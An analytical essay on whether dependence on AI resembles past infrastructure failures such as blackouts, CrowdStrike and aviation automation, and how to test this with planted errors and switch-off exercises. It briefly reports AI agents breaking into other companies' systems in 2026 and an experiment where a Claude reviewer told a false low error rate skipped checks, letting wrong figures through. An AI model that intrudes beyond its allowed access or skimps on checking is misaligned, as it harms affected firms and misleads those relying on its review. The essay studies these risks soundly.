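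The task force on the 2003 blackout found its causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). Overgrown trees, poor operator training and operators' inability to see trouble in neighbouring systems had all contributed before, and previous investigators had recommended remedies for each.

The task force also found a case in which people had removed a useful protection. In August 1996, a disturbance in the western states cut off 28,000 megawatts of demand. An automatic safety scheme would have kept the loss below 7,200 megawatts, but it was out of service. The operators restored it afterwards. The case supports both sides, because a safety margin disappeared in normal times and returned after a disaster.

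Congress made reliability rules for the electricity grid compulsory in 2005, and regulators approved 83 standards in 2007. The approval came 42 years after the first great blackout and four years after the second. A critic can fairly call this learning, but the rules were voluntary for most of that time, and it took the second blackout to make them compulsory.

Nuclear power stations did better in the 2003 blackout because American regulators already required emergency generators that would keep safety systems running if the grid failed. Nine American reactors shut down automatically. Their operators kept them safe, and the reactors began producing electricity again three to eight days later. The generators only let the reactors stop safely, which takes much less capacity than continuing to run. Likewise, a hospital that depends on AI might be unable to do all its usual work without it but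 still keep its patients safe until the AI is working again.

### How close Texas came to losing its grid

The Texas grid failed in very cold weather in February 2021. The official account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the grid reliability body (NERC). More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly because of the power cuts. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the Texas economy lost between $80 billion and $130 billion.

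Frozen equipment caused 44.2% of the power station failures across the region, and fuel problems caused 31.4%, mostly because natural gas wells and processing plants were also freezing. For over two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts was unavailable in Texas, nearly half the highest winter demand the state had ever recorded.

Grid operators cut off customers to keep supply and demand in balance. Some were gas facilities that supplied the power stations, so the cuts reduced the fuel available to make electricity. This feedback resembles the forced sales that spread one bank's losses to others, but it did not depend on borrowing.

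Before dawn on 15 February, the grid's frequency, which drops when demand exceeds supply, fell so low that operators had nine minutes to raise it. After that, about 17,000 megawatts of generation could have switched off to protect itself, possibly blacking out the whole Texas grid. The frequency stayed below the critical level for more than four minutes. According to an NBC DFW headline, the state grid operator estimated that Texas was 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a blackout that could have lasted months.

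No one can check the operator's estimate of "months", but there is good reason to think that restarting would have been slow. Clark, Chasanov and colleagues (2024) reported in *FERC-NERC Blackstart Report* that 82% of the generators Texas would have needed first in a restart were unavailable during the storm. Most utilities had no such generators in 1965. Texas had them by 2021, but the weather that nearly collapsed the grid had disabled most of them too. A backup offers little protection if it fails for the same reason as the main system, as would happen with two AI suppliers whose models make the same mistakes.

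Texas had been warned. FERC and NERC count four cold-weather events in ten years that endangered the grid, starting with one in 2011 that led to detailed advice on protecting equipment. In 2021, 26 generating units in Texas still had no winter plan. Across the region, 81% of the failures due to freezing happened at temperatures the units should have withstood by their owners' own figures. FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said that the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on". NERC's rules were already compulsory by then, but they did not require the winter preparations the investigators had recommended.

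The storm is also weak evidence that dependence makes failures costlier over time, as step 4 requires. The 2003 blackout cost between $80 and $200 for each person affected, and the Texas one between about $18,000 and $29,000. But Texas was freezing, burst pipes did much of the damage, and the two estimates use different methods, so little of this difference is evidence about dependence.

The deaths are better evidence. People who lost electric heating tried to keep warm in other ways, and FERC and NERC list deaths from carbon monoxide and a house fire that killed a grandmother and three children who had been using a fireplace. Improvised substitutes can be dangerous when people have no practice with them and no suitable equipment. But some of Texas's neighbours coped much better in the same storm. The grid operator for the region to the east imported nearly 13,000 megawatts from areas with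 milder weather, while Texas could import just over 1,000.

### A new kind of failure in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. European law requires an expert panel to investigate a blackout on this scale. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the 49-member panel's findings. The panel had a technical brief, and the report's summary does not count deaths or costs.

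Excessive voltage caused the blackout, whereas most large blackouts involve too little power or voltage. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage rises too far. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it up further and made others disconnect. Three groups of generators in the south and west of Spain disconnected in about 20 seconds. Two seconds later, the Iberian grid was falling out of sync with the rest of Europe's grid.

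Automatic systems in both countries then cut off customers, as they were designed to do when supply falls short, but could not stop the collapse. The panel explains that lightly loaded lines make voltage rise, so cutting off customers doesn't fix excess voltage. Spain also had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but staff switched it on by hand, and about 42% of the equipment's capacity was not connected when the collapse began.

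ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes that day's blackout as the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years and the first of its kind. Because it was the first, the critic can't say that Europe had ignored the lesson. The blackout is a difficulty for step 6 because protections built after past failures are suited to those failures. The operators could have followed every rule they inherited and still been exposed to this one.

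Recovery was fast, taking 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Power Peak Digest reports that, after some failed attempts, engineers restarted parts of Spain as eight separate small grids within about three hours and then reconnected them. This is progress compared with the power stations that could not restart themselves in 1965, and it is the best evidence in these cases that societies build margins and keep them.

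### Computers that failed together

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits, so many systems would read the year 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs. Few serious failures occurred when the date came.

The critic could present the Y2K repairs as protection built before a disaster, and they are the clearest case in this section. But everyone knew years ahead when the failure would come and what would cause it, and managers could not postpone the deadline. None of this holds for AI. Economists have also questioned how much the repairs achieved. John Quiggin pointed out in a 2005 article that countries that had done much less also had few problems. If he is right, the repairs show that people will pay for protection against a threat with a known date, but not that the protection was needed.

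The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 came without warning. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and the update made that software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. Computers crashed, and crashed again when they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included those of airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the largest American companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion.

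CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Staff had to go to many of them and delete a file by hand, so the recovery depended on ordinary fallback capacity, people who could work on a computer directly. The company then began releasing updates in stages, as other software companies had done for years, so that a fault would show up on a few machines before it reached the rest.

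Three cloud failures occurred within about a month in late 2025. On 20 October, a flaw in the automatic system that Amazon's cloud service uses to manage internet addresses left an important address blank, causing around 15 hours of disruption. The system could not repair the error, so engineers had to intervene. On 29 October, a wrong setting disrupted Microsoft's cloud for more than eight hours. On 18 November, a file that had doubled in size crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites. ChatGPT was among the services that went down.

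None of these companies had to close, and their customers were soon working again. But these failures are not evidence that safety improved afterwards, as it did after the great blackouts. No law like the one behind the Iberian inquiry required an independent panel to investigate, so each company published an account of its own failure and chose its own remedies. The three faults had different causes, but in each case an error that should have affected one component spread through a service that thousands of firms depended on.

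Recovery by society can also hide failures among its members, and an industry can be safe as a whole while many of its firms are not. In 2023 KNP Logistics, a British haulage group with about 700 employees, collapsed after criminals locked it out of its computers. The economy absorbed the loss easily.

### Why flying became safer

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that passengers' risk of dying fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Over the same period, computers took over most of the routine flying.

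Pilots did lose some skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

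The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 showed how this can matter. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The plane was still flyable, but the pilots' inputs put it into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had not understood what was happening and never recognised the stall.

Aviation gives some support to the first four steps of the AI argument, yet its total risk still fell. Even if lost skill had caused every airline death in 2018–2022, keeping that skill could have prevented at most one death per 13.7 million boardings, a tiny loss next to the 39-fold fall in risk. This is the strongest evidence for the critic. The electricity cases offer nothing like it, because nobody can compare the grid with a version that people run by hand.

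Automation was only one cause of the gain in aviation safety. Better engines, radar, and ground-collision warnings also helped. Investigators recovered flight recorders and published their findings, and regulators could ground a type of aircraft. Pilots also have to return regularly to a simulator, where instructors make the automation fail on purpose. Airlines pay for this training, and pilots can lose their jobs if they do badly, whereas accountants who use AI face no such test.

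Even in aviation, much of this came after people had died. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. Later that year it required simulator training in recovering from a full stall, following a 2009 crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people. But in 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

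The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are closer to an AI failure than an autopilot switching itself off is, because the automation acted wrongly. Software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was about to stall. The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. Airlines kept flying the model for more than four months, until a second crash killed 157. Regulators around the world then grounded it.

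### How much protection came only after a disaster

| Failure | Warning beforehand | Main protection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout of 1965 | Loss of the same plant's output in 1956 | Voluntary reliability council, 1968 |
| Blackout of 2003 | Earlier blackouts with similar causes | Compulsory standards, 2007 |
| Texas, 2021 | Freeze of 2011 and advice that followed | Compulsory winter preparation |
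| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | No earlier blackout of this kind in Europe | Recommendations on voltage control, 2026 |
| Year-2000 date error | Exact date known years ahead | Repairs made before the date |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Staged updates already common elsewhere | Staged updates |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Earlier cases of iced speed sensors | New sensors, more practice by hand |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | The first crash, before the second | Grounding and redesigned software |

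Of these cases, only the year-2000 repairs came entirely before the damage. In most of the others, someone had already seen the weakness, but a smaller failure had not been enough to make those in charge fix it. Choosing famous disasters as examples exaggerates this pattern, because blackouts that maintenance crews prevent don't get official reports. Hospitals' emergency generators and the nuclear regulator's rules show that some margins exist before they are needed.

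Still, showing that societies eventually learn isn't enough to support the objection. If protection follows disasters, the first failure of a new kind hits people who depend on a system and have little protection against that failure. Electricity was already almost universal in American cities when people discovered during a blackout that most power stations couldn't restart themselves. The damage was bearable because the blackout ended by morning, not because anyone had prepared for a longer one.

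### What a history of recoveries can prove

A society that has recovered from every failure so far may have been safe or lucky. If each major failure had a 20% chance of causing permanent collapse, a society would recover from ten in a row about 11% of the time. Ten recoveries make a risk that high unlikely, but they are little evidence against a risk of 2% or 5%, which would be very worrying for a society that expects many more failures.

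Near misses make the record look better than it is. Texas is counted as a recovery, with a loss of perhaps $105 billion, the middle of the estimate. Suppose that on one such night in ten the frequency would not have risen in time, and that the resulting blackout of weeks or months would have cost ten times as much. The average cost of such a night would then be about $200 billion. Nine times out of ten, anyone judging only from what happened would underestimate that average by almost half.

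Selection can also make a technology look safer than it is, because only societies that survived can look back and judge it. This distorts the record only when the same failure could remove everyone who might report it, or when nobody looks for those who dropped out. A survey on how well companies handled an outage, for example, gets no answers from firms that went bankrupt. The problem is smaller for blackouts, because people outside the affected area can report them. If Texas had lost power for months, people elsewhere would have recorded it, and the failure would have counted against electricity. Historians likewise know plenty about societies that did not survive.

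An AI failure that no outsider could observe is only a remote possibility. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that even a civilisation-wide disaster may be recoverable if people keep enough capacity to restore a viable future. They also warn that evidence for one step on a path to permanent loss is not evidence for the rest. Having recovered from every past failure is therefore weak evidence about the risk of permanent loss, and severe failures would not show that it was coming.

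Recovering well may even encourage people to take more risk. *minsky and the double tap*, a newsletter essay that its writer calls "structured speculation", gives the example of the fall in technology shares after 2000. The fall did surprisingly little harm to the wider economy, which the essay attributes to the low interest rates the US Federal Reserve set in response. Those rates also helped to inflate the housing bubble that burst in 2007–2008. The essay argues that a "non-crisis can be just as dangerous as a crisis", because a well-handled crisis can leave people too confident and make regulators more willing to relax their rules.

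Applied to AI, this suggests a version of step 6 in which people go back to AI because the last failure turned out fine, whereas in the false-correction loop in Meng's model they go back because they have work to finish. CrowdStrike reported keeping about 97% of its existing subscription business in the months after the crash. Its customers may have stayed because they correctly judged that the company had fixed its update process, because leaving was too much trouble, or because they were overconfident. The figure doesn't show which. The essay's housing example has the same weakness, since the Federal Reserve had many reasons for low interest rates and the bubble had other causes.

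### Failures that nobody sees

Engineers could fix electricity, aviation and computing systems after each failure because they could tell that a failure had happened. In a blackout, people know within seconds that the power is out and where, and they know when it returns. A plane crash leaves wreckage and two flight recorders. The CrowdStrike failure caused a blue screen on affected computers.

The year-2000 error caused at least one failure of the opposite kind, in which the computer kept running and its results looked normal. A hospital computer in Sheffield used the mother's age, among other things, to estimate the chance that an unborn child had Down's syndrome, and from January 2000 it got the ages wrong. The *Guardian* reported in September 2001 that 154 women had received incorrect results before staff noticed in May 2000, and that four of them later gave birth to children with the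 condition.

Most of the AI errors that matter here are like the Sheffield one. If an AI system makes a bad decision in 1% of cases and nobody notices for two years, the bad decisions add up to about a week's worth of all its decisions. That could easily do more harm than a week without the system, because most decisions can wait, while a wrong one takes effect. Correcting the errors would also mean finding the affected cases after people have acted on them, because there is no outage to fix by restoring the system.

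There are exceptions on both sides. When AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, the owners noticed, and AI laboratories paused some of their work. Blackouts can also have hidden effects. In *Lights Out* (2012), Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the 2003 blackout had caused about 90 extra deaths in New York, far more than officials had counted. They could estimate this because the city records every death and the time of the power failure was known exactly. To estimate the hidden effects of an AI failure in the same way, researchers would need to know when the system began to fail.

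Electricity also differs from AI in that it makes no decisions. It runs the machine that a person has decided to use, and the person still knows how to use it when the power returns. Reliance on AI often means handing over the decision itself, such as which applicant to interview or which drug to give. Someone who has stopped making a kind of decision may no longer know what a good one looks like, and so may not recognise what they have lost as they would in a power cut. The precedents are therefore good for AI outages, reasonable for automation with the kind of supervision found in aviation, and poor for judgements that nobody reviews.

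### Normal technology or a new kind of dependence

Two 2025 essays disagree about whether this difference matters enough to set AI apart. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that electricity and the internet are the right comparisons. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could take away people's influence over their own societies without any single disaster.

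Narayanan and Kapoor separate what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They think people will increasingly specify and supervise the work of AI systems, and companies will avoid systems they can't control because those make too many costly errors. They recommend that societies build resilience by preparing to limit the damage from failures and recover from them.

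Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they need people. Governments need them to pay taxes and fill armies, and companies need workers and customers, so both have to keep people reasonably satisfied. If AI can do the work, that pressure weakens. Competition then pushes each company or government to use more AI, whether or not anyone wants the overall result. The effects also spread between institutions, as when companies that need fewer workers use their wealth to influence the state.

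The history of electricity does not settle this. Electric motors replaced muscle, but factories still needed people to run them and decide what to make. Kulveit and colleagues could accept every recovery described above, because none involved institutions that no longer needed people. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI will also create new work, particularly supervision, and that people have no reason to give AI the authority that would make human workers and decision-makers unnecessary.

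Evidence from AI agents partly supports each side. Users of Claude Code have increasingly let it run commands without asking, and they would presumably have been slower to do so if they feared serious errors. But the same users often rejected its plans, so they were still deciding what it should do and had delegated the steps more than the goals. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

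Unlike the six steps, the argument of Kulveit and colleagues needs no quiet period that ends in a crash. Disempowerment could come entirely through systems that work well. The objection about recovery therefore doesn't apply to it, but it is harder to check than Minsky's version, which predicts crises that one could look for. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing over work, however much, is not enough to disempower people as long as they keep effective power to decide, alternatives they could switch to, and institutions able to change the arrangement. By that test, a city that runs entirely on electricity has lost very little, because its citizens can still vote to replace the power company.

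The pace of change matters to the arguments of both essays. The United States took 42 years after its first great blackout to make reliability rules compulsory. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there may be time to learn in the same way. But if offices and hospitals hand decisions to AI as quickly as programmers have let it run commands, they could depend on it for years before anyone writes a rule for keeping a fallback.

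## What evidence would show that the analogy holds or fails

Each of the six steps predicts something that researchers could measure without waiting for a disaster. Economists have tested Minsky's own claim this way, and their study is the best guide to how much data a similar test for AI would need.

### Calm and crises in 211 years of finance

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, asked whether banking crises tend to follow unusually calm stock markets. They used inflation-adjusted monthly share prices for 60 countries, starting in 1800 for Britain and the United States and ending in 2010. They took the crises from a list by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which has 259 for these countries. The list includes a banking crisis if at least one financial institution closed, merged or was taken over by the public sector, or if a government gave large-scale help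 to an important one.

They measured each year's volatility as the standard deviation of its twelve monthly returns. Normal volatility differs between countries and changes over the decades, so they compared each year with a trend fitted only to that country's earlier years. If the trend had included later years, later events would have affected which years counted as calm.

After allowing for income, inflation, government debt and political institutions, the study found that volatility below its trend predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. For each percentage point below trend over the previous year, the probability of a crisis rose by 0.64 points. The increase was 0.68 points when volatility was averaged over two years, 1.01 over five and 0.84 over ten. (The paper writes "1%" throughout, which seems to mean percentage points.) A typical rich country has a banking crisis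 once in 37 years, or a 2.7% chance each year, so five years at one point below trend would raise the annual risk to about 3.7%. Even then, a calm spell would most likely be followed by another year without a crisis.

Danielsson and colleagues think the peak at five years makes sense because people need a few calm years to change their expectations, but after ten years the calm seems normal and they no longer take extra risk because of it. In the simple version of Minsky, by contrast, a longer calm is always more dangerous.

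*Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (2018) notes that the warning indicators economists had in 2008 did not work well, and tests whether low volatility would do better. Given one year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, its estimates assigned the crisis year the higher risk 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, on data from an earlier study of credit booms, low volatility scored 80% and credit growth 72%, though the two models differed in other ways. Together they scored 85%.

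They also tested whether people took more risk between the calm and the crisis. Unusually high lending followed periods of low volatility in 37 countries since the 1960s, and unusually high leverage in the financial sector followed them in 31 countries since the 1980s. An AI study would need this test too, because calm could come before crises for reasons unrelated to risk-taking.

The result has limits, most of which Danielsson and colleagues report. They found no significant link before 1914, when stock markets mattered less and most banks were partnerships. They also found none in 24 OECD countries from 1967 to 2006, although the same countries showed the usual link over the full two centuries. They attribute the missing link to the small number of crises in the shorter sample, so 40 years of records from 24 countries were not enough to detect an effect they consider strong.

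Unusually high volatility may be dangerous as well. Its effect was not statistically significant in the full sample, but it may have been as large as the effect of low volatility, and after 1945 both predicted crises. In an earlier version, *Learning from history* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2016), both made stock market crises more likely, but neither had much to do with currency crises. *The stabilizing effect of volatility in financial markets* (2017) reports that the daily prices of 1,071 New York shares were most stable at moderate volatility, though that study concerns share prices, not banks.

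Another result bears on step 6, in which people do not rebuild after a failure. Countries that had suffered a banking crisis in the previous five years were less likely to have another. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people may become warier after a crisis. If AI users behaved the same way, their caution would return for at least a few years.

### What would play the part of volatility

Volatility is a good measure of calm in markets because anyone can calculate it from prices in the same way for every country, and prices move whether or not a particular investor is watching. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the number of failures that users notice per 1,000 tasks, compared with what the same users noticed in earlier years. A hospital department that used to notice 20 faulty summaries per 1,000 and now notices 5 has become calm, but one that has always noticed 5 has not.

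Unlike share prices, the number of failures people notice falls when they stop checking, even if the error rate stays the same. Someone outside the team therefore has to audit a random sample of outputs to estimate the true error rate. Researchers can then ask users what share of outputs they think are wrong. If users' estimates are lower than the audited rate, their perceived risk has fallen too far.

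A study modelled on the financial one would also need a list of AI crises. Reinhart and Rogoff defined banking crises without looking at volatility, and AI researchers would need an equally strict definition, set in advance so that they couldn't pick cases to fit the pattern they expected. They might count only failures that stop or corrupt a tenth of an industry's AI-assisted work for a day. The list might then stay empty for years, so for now the earlier steps are easier to test than the crisis itself.

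### Six predictions

| Step | If the analogy holds | If it fails | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quiet lowers perceived risk | Users' estimates of the error rate fall further than the audited rate | Estimates fall in line with the audited rate, or stay above it | Regular questions to users, plus outside audits of random outputs |
| 2. People check less and delegate more | More errors get past users than would get past a well-informed checker, especially after a long quiet period | Missed errors stay level or fall as the AI improves | Planted errors at several error rates; staggered upgrades |
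| 3. Fallback capacity shrinks | People and backups can do a falling share of the work each year | The share holds steady | Repeated exercises with the AI switched off |
| 4. Failures cost more | The same kind of failure costs more after a long quiet period than after a short one | Cost doesn't depend on how long the quiet lasted | Incident records that include severity |
| 5. Failures hit many users at once | Different suppliers fail on the same tasks or days, and outside help runs short | Failures stay with one supplier, and its customers switch quickly | The same tasks sent to several suppliers; outage logs |
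| 6. People do not rebuild | A year after a failure, fallback capacity is no higher than just before it | It is higher and stays higher | Switch-off exercises before and after real failures |

Tests of steps 3 and 5 could support the analogy even if calm had no effect. People lose practice whether or not they feel safe, as in Lambiotte's model, and suppliers can make the same mistakes whatever their customers believe. Calm matters in steps 1, 2 and 4. The cleanest test of step 4 would compare firms that rely on AI equally but have had quiet periods of different lengths.

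### Planted errors

Researchers can measure what share of errors people catch by planting errors in known places. Airports have long done this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. To test reliance on AI, researchers could put a wrong dose or a false quotation into a few outputs and count how many of these errors staff report before anyone acts on them.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. About a quarter of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Because errors were so frequent, the experts had far more reason to be suspicious than someone using a good AI system at work.

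A low catch rate may be sensible when errors are rare, so researchers need a benchmark for how much checking is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, offers one. It models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. A sensible checker stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work on average. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with one that gets through. Checking then saves time only if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time.

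| AI's true error rate | Sensible checking time per task | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

A catch rate that falls from 92% to 58% as errors become rarer may be exactly right. The warning sign is a rise in the number of errors missed per 1,000 tasks. Someone who believes the AI is wrong 2% of the time when the true rate is 10% checks for 4.3 minutes and misses 42 errors per 1,000 tasks, five times the sensible number. The volunteers who searched for rare tools in photographs pass this test, because they missed fewer tools in total when tools were rare. The benchmark is approximate, since the sensible number of misses changes somewhat if people search differently.

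Lijo also ran an experiment that would suit human checkers, but with AI reviewers instead. A Claude model checked short financial briefs containing nine figures, and Lijo controlled both the true error rate and the rate the reviewer was told. When 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure and the reviewer knew this, no wrong figure got through. When the true rate was still 30% but Lijo told the reviewer it was 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so the false belief did harm only by making it check less.

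A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. One AI model following costs written into its instructions is weak evidence about people, but the same experiment would be easy to run with them. Researchers could give staff the same drafts and vary only the stated error rate, which would separate the effect of perceived risk on checking from the effect of better AI.

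Planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure. In Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A convincing omission, such as an allergy missing from a patient summary, is much harder to plant than a wrong number, so a test made up mostly of wrong numbers will make staff look more alert than they are.

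Planting errors also ends the quiet period that researchers want to study. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of tasks and researchers plant errors in another 2%, staff meet errors 21 times as often as before. At a realistic rate of one planted error per 1,000 tasks, a test with 100 planted errors needs 100,000 tasks, which is feasible for a large hospital group or insurer but not for a small firm.

### Switching the AI off

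Like the debt in Meng's model, lost fallback capacity stays hidden while the AI is working. To measure it, a firm has to create the stress itself by taking AI away from a team on an unannounced date. The firm would record how much work the team finishes in the first hour, day and week, how many errors it makes, and how long it takes to return to normal. The first-hour figures matter because attention may come back within days, as Pedersen and colleagues suspected, while skill would take longer.

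Netflix built a program that switches off its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to design services that keep running when servers fail. The closest equivalent for people is an experiment by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to Lijo's reanalysis, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. In early 2025, they spent about 24% more hours in total when they could use AI. In a follow-up late that year, the nine who returned spent about 25% fewer hours when they could use it.

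Taken literally, the results imply that losing AI would have made these programmers more productive in early 2025 and a quarter less productive by the end of the year. But METR warned that selection affected the follow-up, and the comparison can't show whether the programmers had become worse at working without AI or the AI had improved. To separate these explanations, a firm would need to time unaided work on similar tasks every year. It would also need to record output with AI, since fallback capacity can fall even if skills hold.

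Such exercises need to be large. Lijo calculates that METR's experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 25%, and that detecting 10% would take roughly 1,350 tasks. A team of 16 could lose 5% of its unaided speed each year without a test the size of METR's detecting it. Staff may also use AI anyway, as many participants did when Shen and Tamkin asked them to work without it in their pilot studies. A single team without AI can borrow help from the next one, so the exercise will overstate what the firm could do if every team, or every firm, lost its AI at once.

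Financial regulators come closest to running exercises for a whole industry. Since March 2025, British banks and insurers have had to be able to keep important services running within disruption limits they set in advance. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, which runs through 2026, tests the effects of a cloud provider's failure. The Bank plans to publish general findings in summer 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the industry simulated the loss of a global cloud provider in October 2026, and that the Bank's 2027 test will include a scenario about the most advanced AI models.

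None of this yet measures fallback capacity as step 3 defines it. The 2027 scenario seems to treat AI mainly as a source of cyberattacks. In a survey cited by Business Quarter, 88% of financial firms expected AI's cyber capabilities to affect their risks within two years. In the Bank's previous test, in 2024, firms modelled the impact of hypothetical disruptions, supplied data and attended workshops. A bank can estimate on paper how long a payment system would be down, but it will have much more trouble estimating how well its staff could assess loans by hand after three years of approving AI assessments. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was considering a broader test.

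### Upgrades, shared errors and incident records

An employer can use a new model release to run a simple experiment. It could randomly choose 100 teams to switch to the new model in January and another 100 to switch in April, then compare the two groups in the months between. Suppose the new model cuts the audited error rate from 4% to 2%. If the early teams go from missing 8 errors per 1,000 tasks to missing 5, the upgrade has made their work safer despite any drop in checking. If they go from missing 8 to missing 15, more errors are getting through despite the better model, which is the strongest form of step 2.

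The lottery for early access matters because suppliers often give new models first to customers who pay more, and those customers may differ from the rest. Researchers would also have to compare the same kinds of task, since people give a better model harder work. A small effect after three months could be the start of a larger one, because in the financial data one calm year had about 63% of the effect of five calm years.

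For step 5, an industry body could send the same 1,000 audited tasks to every major supplier each quarter. If two suppliers are each wrong on 5% of tasks and their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on about two or three tasks. If they always fail on the same tasks, they will both be wrong on 50. A rise from, say, 10 to 30 at unchanged error rates would make a second supplier a much weaker backup. Earlier measurements of shared errors mostly used exam questions, but these tasks should come from real work. Litvak's result gives some hope for checking by several AI systems, because pooling them helped, and it would not have if they had all missed the same errors. But Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate when systems are pooled.

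Incident records could test step 4 if they include the severity of each incident. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major technology incidents and grade them by criteria that include the number of clients affected, duration and cost. If the reports also included how long the firm had relied on an AI system and when that system had last failed, researchers could compare the damage from similar failures after long and short periods without failure.

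The number of reports is a poor measure of safety on its own, because people can report only the errors they notice. Planted errors can correct for this by showing what share staff catch. If a hospital reports 40 AI errors in a year when its staff catch 80% of the planted ones, it probably had about 50. If it reports 20 the next year but staff catch only 20%, it probably had about 100. A manager who saw only the drop in reports would relax, so in this case the incident record would help create the false calm of step 1.

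### What a quiet period can prove

Suppose an industry uses AI for 36 months without a crisis. If the risk were 8% a month, the chance of such a record would be 0.92^36, or about 5%. This record therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only monthly risks above about 8%. A risk just under that would still mean about a 63% chance of a crisis in any given year. As a rule of thumb, which Lijo applies to audits of AI drafts, the highest risk that a clean record leaves open is 3 divided by the number of clean trials. Banking crises occur once in 37 years, and ruling out a risk that high would take about 110 years without a crisis.

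This calculation assumes that the risk is constant, whereas in the AI argument it climbs during quiet periods. If the risk rose steadily from zero, the same 36 months would rule out only a current risk above about 15% a month. The most recent months are the best evidence of the current risk, but there are always few of them.

Adding more firms strengthens the record only as far as their failures are independent. If they were fully independent, 36 quiet months at each of 1,000 firms would rule out a risk above about 0.1% a year for each firm. But if the firms all depend on one system, they have all observed the same 36 months, and the record is no stronger than a single firm's. Step 5 therefore limits the data available for testing the other steps. The same applies to countries, which is one reason Danielsson and colleagues grouped their crises into 48 episodes and checked that volatility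 had been low before those too.

The claim that calm breeds fragility can't be refuted if quiet years count as a sign that fragility is building and a crisis counts as proof that it was. Danielsson and colleagues avoided this by comparing calm periods with less calm ones and counting false alarms as well as hits. Proponents of the AI version would need to name in advance the firms or professions they expect the next failure to hurt most, and say how much worse these should do than comparable users who had been less calm.

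Sceptics can protect their view in the same way, by reading a visible failure as proof that users stay alert, a year without failures as proof that the technology is safe, and any recovery as proof that societies adapt. They should say beforehand how low a catch rate, or how slow a recovery, would count against their view.

### Results that should change minds

Someone who believes the analogy should lose confidence in it if users' estimates of the error rate stay close to the audited rate over several upgrades and users do not miss more planted errors. This would remove the part of the argument that comes from Minsky. Lost skill would remain a worry, but a firm could treat it as an ordinary training cost. The believer should concede more if firms that have been through a serious outage perform better in switch-off exercises a year later and still do after two or three, because fragility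 could then not build up from one failure to the next.

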